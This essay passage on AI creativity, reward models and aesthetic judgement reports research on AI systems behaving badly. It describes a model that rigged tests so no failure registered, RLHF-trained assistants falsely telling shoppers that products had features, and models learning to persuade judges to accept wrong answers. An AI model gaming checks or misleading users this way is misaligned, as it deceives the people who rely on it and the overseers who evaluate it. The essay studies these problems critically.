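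The same distinction matters for six papers OpenAI posted in December 2026. They argue against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard smooth sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the proof Lean accepted doesn't cover that claim.

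Lean is an unusually strict checker. Many other verifiable rewards depend on a few tests, which a model can learn to pass without solving the problem. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that found ways to make its programs quit before the tests ran, so no test failed. The score measured whether any test had failed, and the researchers had taken the absence of failures as a sign that the code worked.

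Even Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting or a proof illuminating. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but they worry that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Deciding which definitions and theorems belong in a library that others will build on takes more judgement than checking that the proofs are correct.

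### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no checker, so developers also use human ratings. Usually they show people two answers, A and B, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which one people will choose. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people choose A is

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Truth raises an answer's score if it leads people to choose that answer, but so does anything else that has the same effect.

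The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of speaker whom such a reward might produce. *On Bullshit*, his 1986 essay republished as a book in 2005, distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar tries to lead people away from what he believes is true, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and may well be right by accident. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

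Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which is designed to produce text that looks human. They distinguish *soft bullshit*, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from *hard bullshit*, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether the program has anything like intentions.

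One could object that only something that could care can be faulted for indifference; a thermometer, for example, isn't indifferent to the temperature. Hicks and colleagues can reply that soft bullshit doesn't require a mind, but then the charge is much weaker, since Frankfurt's orator is objectionable partly because he knows better.

Sarah Fisher (2024) gave a more useful reply in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She agrees that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that whether it does this depends on how developers built it. This seems right. The argument from the training objective fits a base model better than a model later trained with no reward for wrong answers. The probes that separate true statements from false ones also suggest that some models represent whether a statement is true,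 at least for simple facts. How far that representation influences what they write is an empirical question.

### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley (2025), turned this question into a measurement. For each statement, the researchers estimated how probable the model considered it, by asking a separate multiple-choice question, and recorded whether the model asserted it to a user. If ρ is the correlation between the two, their Bullshit Index is

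1 − |ρ|.

A model scores 0 if its assertions always match its beliefs or always contradict them, because in both cases the assertions depend on the beliefs. It scores 1 if its assertions are unrelated to its beliefs.

Suppose a shop assistant believes that five of ten televisions have a certain feature and the other five don't. If he tells customers that four of the first five have it and one of the second five does, the correlation between his beliefs and his claims is 0.6 and the index is 0.4. Suppose he then learns that customers like good news, and starts telling them that nine of the ten have it, including all of the first five. The correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, though his beliefs haven't changed.

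In the main experiment, models advised shoppers about products whose descriptions said that they had the feature a shopper wanted, said that they lacked it, or didn't mention it. Human-feedback training nearly doubled the index, from about 0.38. When the description didn't mention the feature, models told shoppers that the product had it about a fifth of the time before training and more than four fifths of the time after. Shoppers' satisfaction rose by 48%. The models' answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less, so the models seem to have stopped reporting the information they had rather than become confused.

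Liang and colleagues also counted four common forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", claims without evidence, and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. Training made all four more common in the shopping task. Checking each fact separately would miss paltering, because every statement is true.

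The experiment was designed to expose this problem, since shoppers gave their ratings before they could discover that a product lacked the feature, so it doesn't show that human feedback always has this effect. After such training, GPT-4 became better at avoiding popular misconceptions, which raters could look up. But a more ordinary test had a similar result to the shopping task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing its judges. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming.

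So a rating reflects the truth about as well as the rater can detect it in the time available. In a related paper, Liang and colleagues tried to improve ratings in the way Silver and Sutton's cake example suggests. They had people or simulated users rate advice after seeing how it would probably turn out, and models trained on these later ratings were more helpful and less misleading. This works for advice about televisions because a buyer eventually finds out what the television can do.

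### A preference for the familiar

Prose has no such moment of discovery, so the rater's impression has to count for more. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues, found that this impression favours familiar text. When two answers had been rated equally correct, people tended to rate the one with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect in training. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. Suppose the reward for an answer y is its real quality u(y) plus α ln q(y), where q(y) is its original probability and α measures the rater's taste for the familiar. Training then aims at a model that produces y with a probability proportional to

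q(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β).

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first affects their relative probabilities. Take three equally good jokes with original probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If α/β is 4, the exponent is 5, and the probabilities become about 68%, 16% and 16%. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.2. A lower temperature helped in chess because the most common move was often the best one, but here it only reduces variety.

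Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered some of the variety without any training by asking a model for several answers, each with its probability, instead of just one. This suggests that the model could still produce the less common jokes.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, shows that this sameness extends across models built by different companies. They collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and compared the responses of many models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, almost all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Someone who took the same request to a second chatbot would probably have got the same metaphor.

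Rewards can't be the only cause, because people were comparing time to a river in antiquity and all the models learned from much the same text. But post-training seems to contribute. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (Peter West and Christopher Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than their post-trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, such as choosing random numbers and writing original poems.

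Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of many responses, and found that reward models and machine judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. A single score hides such disagreements. If half of all readers give a strange poem 10 out of 10 and half give it 0, it averages 5 and loses to a pleasant poem that everyone gives 6. A model trained on the average will learn to write the pleasant poem every time, although half the readers would have preferred the strange one.

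### Machines that praise nonsense

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge instead. In 2025, Christoph Heilig, a New Testament scholar who works on narrative, tested how well this works for fiction. He had noticed that GPT-5 wrote stories full of images that didn't make sense. In one, a podcaster adjusts his microphone filter as if he were politely counting the teeth of the German language. Other models praised such passages.

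Heilig then wrote his own test texts, starting with a few plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain. In other versions, he replaced sense with literary-sounding material, such as references to the body, fragments of film noir and technical jargon. The models often rated the nonsense higher than the plain version. They had apparently learned what ambitious prose tends to contain and rated texts higher for including it, whether or not it meant anything in context.

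He suspected that GPT-5 had been trained on machine judges' scores and had learned to write what they score highly. That would explain why other models failed to detect its faults, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and models that learned from similar text could share a weakness without being trained this way. His tests of the judges don't depend on this explanation. Using these judges' scores as a reward would push a model towards the nonsense.

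Machine judges of writing match people's preferences more often when they are trained on them. *LitBench* (2025) used pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where readers vote for stories they like. The best general-purpose model matched the readers' preference on 73% of pairs, and judges trained for the task matched it on 78%. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, 2025) set a harder test that combined several collections of judgements about writing, many from professional writers. Leading models did little better than chance, while a specially trained judge was right 74% of the time. When that judge picked the best of several drafts, experienced writers agreed with it in 66% of comparisons.

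These are real improvements, but "right" here means agreeing with particular people. The Reddit judge learned what Reddit voters like, and the other learned mostly what professional writers like. Neither figure could reveal a fault that the voters or the writers shared. A judge's errors also matter less when it chooses among a few drafts than when a model trains against it for thousands of steps and has many opportunities to find whatever the judge overrates.

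Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how many readers admire it, and the withdrawn manuscripts would have been wrong even if no one had noticed. People disagree about whether a story that everybody admires can still be bad in the same way. If literary merit is just readers' response, ratings measure it directly, and we only have to decide whose ratings to use. If merit is something that good judges detect, as Hume thought, ratings are fallible evidence of it, and the only known way to check them is more reading. A program could confirm that no character who dies in chapter two speaks in chapter five, but many dull novels would pass that test.

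## A poem on the beach: does beauty need an author or an experience?

People who rate a story usually assume that somebody wrote it. In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a poem that nobody wrote. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave washes up and withdraws, leaving the second stanza below the first.

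The walker might decide that somebody is responsible for the marks, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea. Otherwise she has to conclude that the waves made them by accident. Knapp and Michaels thought that in that case the marks only look like words. Later a submarine surfaces and people in lab coats come out, delighted that their experiment has worked, which means the marks have an author and are a poem after all.

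Knapp and Michaels concluded that a text's meaning is simply what its author meant. Cleanth Brooks and F. W. Bateson disagreed about Wordsworth's second stanza, in which a dead woman turns with the Earth among rocks and trees. Brooks found in it a lover's horror at how inert she is, and Bateson found comfort that she has become part of nature. They disagree about what Wordsworth meant, so there would be nothing for either critic to be right or wrong about if waves had made the lines.

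Michaels (2025), in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, adds that seeing the marks as a poem already means seeing them as the work of someone who knew English and had the concept of a line of verse, so we don't first recognise a poem and then look for its author.

The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker recognises the words immediately, and that learning where they came from can't turn them back into mere marks. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* replies that reading the words already involves treating them as intended, and that a reader can be mistaken about whether they were. It cites Stanley Fish's example of a rock that seems to have "help" carved into it, where anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop interpreting them.

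Both sides seem partly right. A hiker who knows about the erosion can still say what "help" means in English, but she has no reason to look for an injured climber. The conventions of English give the marks a possible use, although nobody has used them. That is nearly all there is to say about the meaning of marks on a rock, but critics often want to know how a poet was using words, for instance whether a line is ironic, and they can't learn that from a dictionary.

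### Neither a poet nor a wave

In 1982, Knapp and Michaels thought the only real issue about computers was whether they can have intentions, a question their argument doesn't answer. The journal *Critical Inquiry* returned to their essay in June 2023 with *Again Theory*, a forum on language models. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, summarises Knapp and Michaels's position there as the view that ChatGPT's texts aren't really texts, so readers who find meaning in them are deluded, if sometimes pleasantly.

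In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Ted Underwood, another contributor, sees the models as a triumph for twentieth-century theorists who held that language is a system that shapes what people can think. He also points out that Knapp and Michaels differ from the critics who call models "stochastic parrots". Those critics treat meaning and intent as separate and argue that words need a connection to intent, while Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated.

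A language model's poem fits neither of the walker's explanations well. It is in English and has lines because people who knew English and wrote verse produced the training text, and training preserved those patterns. The waves' poem and the words that ants trace in sand are in English only by accident. But perhaps nobody meant the model's particular poem, since the engineers wanted a machine that could write verse and didn't choose the words. So the poem's words could have the derivative meaning that Lederman and Mahowald describe even if no one's intentions determine whether the fifth line is ironic.

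Some kinds of reading don't depend on an author's purposes. Bewes, in *What if?*, replies to Michaels that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. He cites Toni Morrison, who showed that the history of Africans and African Americans can be read in Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. A critic could read a model's elegies the same way, to find out what kinds of people are mourned in its training text.

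A poem's beauty is hard to separate from its meaning, so the dispute about meaning matters for beauty too. If the marks on the beach aren't language, they can still be beautiful as a pattern, as ripples are, but not in the way that Wordsworth's poem is.

### A sunset and an elegy

Perlow, in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, reports that his poet friends now concede that models can write poems, but insist that the poems lack style, emotion, creativity "or something". That objection leaves open what exactly is missing. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, warn that people tend to define the human as whatever isn't algorithmic. A critic who assumes in advance that a machine's work lacks a quality can't learn from examining the work whether the quality is there.

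Suppose someone asks a model for an elegy, and it writes eight new lines that readers find as moving as Wordsworth's. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, implies that the elegy lacks nothing. It argues that good writing makes people think or feel, and compares such writing to a sunset over a lake, which is beautiful although nobody meant anything by it. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley took a related position in 1946, arguing that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging the poem.

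But a poem, unlike a sunset, can be witty, sentimental or dishonest. Some of a poem's qualities also depend on when somebody wrote it. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century Frenchman called Pierre Menard composes passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote*, and the narrator finds their style affected and archaic, though it was ordinary Spanish for Cervantes. Similarly, comparing time to a river was original when the first poet did it but isn't when a chatbot does it today. The eight lines would have the same rhythm whoever wrote them, but how original they are might depend on the author.

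Readers also trust an author to have reasons for puzzling phrases. One commenter on the LessWrong essay had Claude Opus 4.6 write a fantasy story and couldn't see what describing sunlight as "long golden razors" added. If a poet he admired had written this, he might have kept looking for a reason. Because a model wrote it, he attributed it to the model's usual trouble with similes. Yet he praised another simile in the same story for cleverly misleading the reader, so he was willing to find a point in the model's words when the text supported one.

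In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) holds that the elegy would lack something because art is communication. He argues that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has none. It can produce "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. He mentions a Google advertisement in which a father has a chatbot write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. The girl's own letter would have come from her, even if it would probably have been like countless others.

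Chiang's argument is convincing about fan letters and apologies, whose value depends mostly on sincerity, but less so about poems. Nobody knows who the woman in Wordsworth's poem was or whether she existed, and readers who learned that he had made her up wouldn't have to stop admiring it. Chiang can reply that an invented grief still comes from someone who has lived among other people and wants to tell them something. That is a real difference between Wordsworth and a model, but it concerns the poem as communication between people, and it doesn't follow that the lines themselves are worse when a model produces them.

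### Counting choices

Chiang also argues that art results from making many choices. A writer chooses nearly every word, so a story of 10,000 words takes something like 10,000 choices, while a prompt of 100 words contains about 100. The program must fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which makes the story bland, or mimic a particular writer, which makes it derivative.

*Literature Is Not a Vibe* (RealClearBooks, 2025) discusses a 1,200-word story that the *Guardian* published in March 2025. ChatGPT wrote it from the prompt "write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". By Chiang's count, the person who wrote the prompt made ten choices, one for each word of the prompt, far fewer than the number of words in the story.

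Chiang allows that a person who controls a program closely enough can be an artist. The film director Bennett Miller revised his prompts and pictures again and again, generating more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Choosing one image from 5,000 takes about as much information as

log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3

yes-or-no choices. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is about as much information as two words of ordinary prose. Even allowing for Miller's prompts and revisions, that seems far too little credit for the selection. A photographer who keeps one frame in 5,000 makes no larger a selection, and we don't hold it against her. The number of choices is therefore a poor measure of artistry, and it matters more what the choices respond to.

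Chiang similarly says that artistry lies in the relation between large choices and small ones. Here his comparison of ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete looks too simple. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to continue a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and found that it had represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". The earlier words of the line depended partly on how it was going to end. This is some of the structure that Chiang thought only an artist's choices would have, though it doesn't show that Claude wanted to tell anyone anything.

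When a person prompts, selects and edits, she can supply the missing intention. Poets have worked this way for a century. Tristan Tzara told them to cut words out of a newspaper, shake them in a bag and copy them down in the order they came out. Farrier's *Closed Rooms and Oracles* discusses a recent example, Sam Riviere's *Conflicted Copy* (2024), a book of poems made with GPT-2. If Riviere keeps a line because of what it does in the poem, he means something by it, even though he didn't think of it. The same is true of Chiang's own example, a shop-bought greeting card. The sender means the message, and is dishonest only if she pretends to have composed it.

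A poet who chooses a poem from a hundred drafts by a machine still hasn't done the work of finding the words. How much this matters depends on what readers value. Readers who admire a poem partly as an achievement will admire this one less, and they lose more than readers who want to know what the poet thinks.

In *The value of human and machine in machine-generated creative contents*, Jin (2025) gives people an even larger role, arguing that they connect a model's output to human experience both when they write the prompt and when they interpret the result. But if interpretation were enough, the walker could also connect the waves' poem to human experience. Texts could then easily have meaning, and understanding a poem would be no different from reading something into it.

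### Hume's critics and Kant's geniuses

Models now judge writing as well as produce it. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the person who contemplates a thing, which suggests that nobody's taste can be mistaken. Yet he also thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be plainly wrong. To reconcile these views, he proposed that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide knowledge of other works and no prejudice.

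He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the empty barrel reveals a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

A language model has compared more works than any critic, and we can test its delicacy by hiding something in a text, much as the two men's delicacy was tested with the barrel. Heilig planted literary-sounding nonsense in a plain story, and the models of 2025 often praised it, though later models may do better. Feeling is a harder problem. On Hume's view, a critic's verdict counts because it expresses a cultivated pleasure. A model that felt nothing could at most predict the verdict, and even a very accurate prediction would depend on there being critics to predict.

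Immanuel Kant was more interested in how beautiful works come about. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he wrote that fine art requires genius, which is entirely opposed to imitation. He argued that Newton could have shown others every step he took, but Homer couldn't have explained how his ideas came together, because he didn't know. Since nonsense can be original, Kant added, a work of genius must also be exemplary, so that later artists can learn from it, ideally by finding an originality of their own.

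A model fine-tuned to write like Han Kang is a clear case of what Kant called imitation, even if readers like the result. Raising the temperature makes a model's word choices less common, but tends to produce original nonsense. Models have also made more progress in mathematics than in literature. Kant's contrast between Newton and Homer might lead us to expect this, but proof checkers are a simpler explanation. Still, whether a work is exemplary depends partly on what happens afterwards. A model's poem would meet that condition if poets began to learn something new from it, and nothing in the training formula rules this out. Kant would probably still not have called the model a genius, because he thought genius was a talent of a mind with imagination and understanding.

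### Why a checklist isn't taste

In "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley explained why judging art can't be a matter of rules. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale, thin and curved, but seeing that it is delicate takes taste. Its delicacy depends on the plain features, but no list of them guarantees it, because another vase with all the features typical of delicacy might be merely insipid. Rules can only exclude qualities. For instance, a picture entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

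Sibley imagined someone without taste who hides this by working out generalisations from what other people say. He would often say the right thing, but a small change in the object could make his generalisations fail without his noticing. Heilig's machine judges fit this description closely.

However, Sibley's argument is about rules that someone could state. A neural network learns from examples and needn't follow any such rule. People also acquire taste largely from examples, with a critic pointing out what to notice. If delicacy depends on a vase's plain features in some complicated way, a network might learn to track it. Sibley would then have to explain what perceiving delicacy adds to detecting it reliably.

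### Judging what one hasn't seen

One answer is that beauty needs an experience. In *Art and Its Objects*, the philosopher Richard Wollheim described what he called the acquaintance principle, that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the thing judged and can be passed from one person to another only within narrow limits. If a friend tells you that a film you haven't seen is three hours long and beautiful, you can repeat the length as something you know, but it would be odd to say "It's beautiful" without adding that she told you so.

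There are several objections to the view that we can judge a work only by experiencing it directly. All the paintings by the Greek artist Apelles are lost, yet it seems reasonable to believe the ancient writers who said they were beautiful. Photographs and recordings often let us judge works we have never encountered directly. And a good description may be enough to judge a conceptual work, such as the urinal Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917. Malcolm Budd responds that we can know from testimony that a painting is beautiful, but we have to experience it to appreciate its beauty.

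This version seems the most defensible, and its implication is fairly clear for a system that has only read about paintings and music. The system can know that Vermeer's light is beautiful in the way that we know about Apelles's lost paintings, just as people born blind know a great deal about colour. If someone described two newly discovered paintings well enough, it could even predict which one critics would prefer, but it wouldn't be appreciating either of them.

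A poem is a harder case because a text-only model receives the poem itself rather than a description of it, and every accurate copy of a poem is as much the poem as any other. But the model receives tokens, and readers get more from a poem than its words. In the last two lines of Wordsworth's elegy, "diurnal" is the only word of more than one syllable. A model can detect this and report that critics have admired the effect. A person who reads the lines aloud also feels the slow turn of the long word among the short ones. Sound can't be essential to every poem, though, since deaf people read poetry.

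Wollheim's principle requires a judge to respond to the work itself instead of its reputation, and it requires that response to be an experience. We can test whether a model meets the first requirement by giving it an unpublished poem, changing a few words and seeing whether its judgement changes for good reasons. Whether it can meet the second depends, as with Mary's red, on whether it has experiences.

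### What a label changes

Human readers also respond to more than the text. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans, with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated samples of ChatGPT's creative writing. Telling them that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 got about 4.7. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. They think readers regard such writing as less authentic.

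The fall is small and compatible with the blind comparisons in which many readers preferred a model's prose. Berg and his colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed since 2024.

The difference can be reasonable even though the text was identical, just as two identical apologies can differ in value if only one is sincere. Hullman and colleagues point out that we read artworks partly as reports from particular circumstances. A reader who took an elegy for the work of a grieving sister, and then learns that a model wrote it, has lost a belief about a real person, so it isn't irrational for her to care less about the poem. Hume would have called the difference bias, at least in part, since he thought a critic should set aside any friendship or enmity towards the author.

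Kant described a similar disappointment. Guests at an inn enjoy a nightingale's song on a summer evening until they discover that the innkeeper has hidden a boy in the bushes to imitate the bird with a reed. Then they can't bear to listen. Kant thought they had cared about the song partly because it came from nature. Readers of an elegy, unlike the guests, usually want the work to have a maker, but in both cases learning the origin can spoil people's interest without changing anything they heard or read.

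Presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and a machine didn't raise its ratings, which is some evidence of prejudice. If readers objected only to the absence of a person who meant the words, a human co-author should have helped, though perhaps they doubted how much the person had contributed. A better test would have readers rate the qualities that depend on a text's origin, such as sincerity and originality, separately from those that don't, such as rhythm. If they rate a poem's rhythm lower when told that a machine wrote it, that drop is bias, because the label doesn't change the rhythm.
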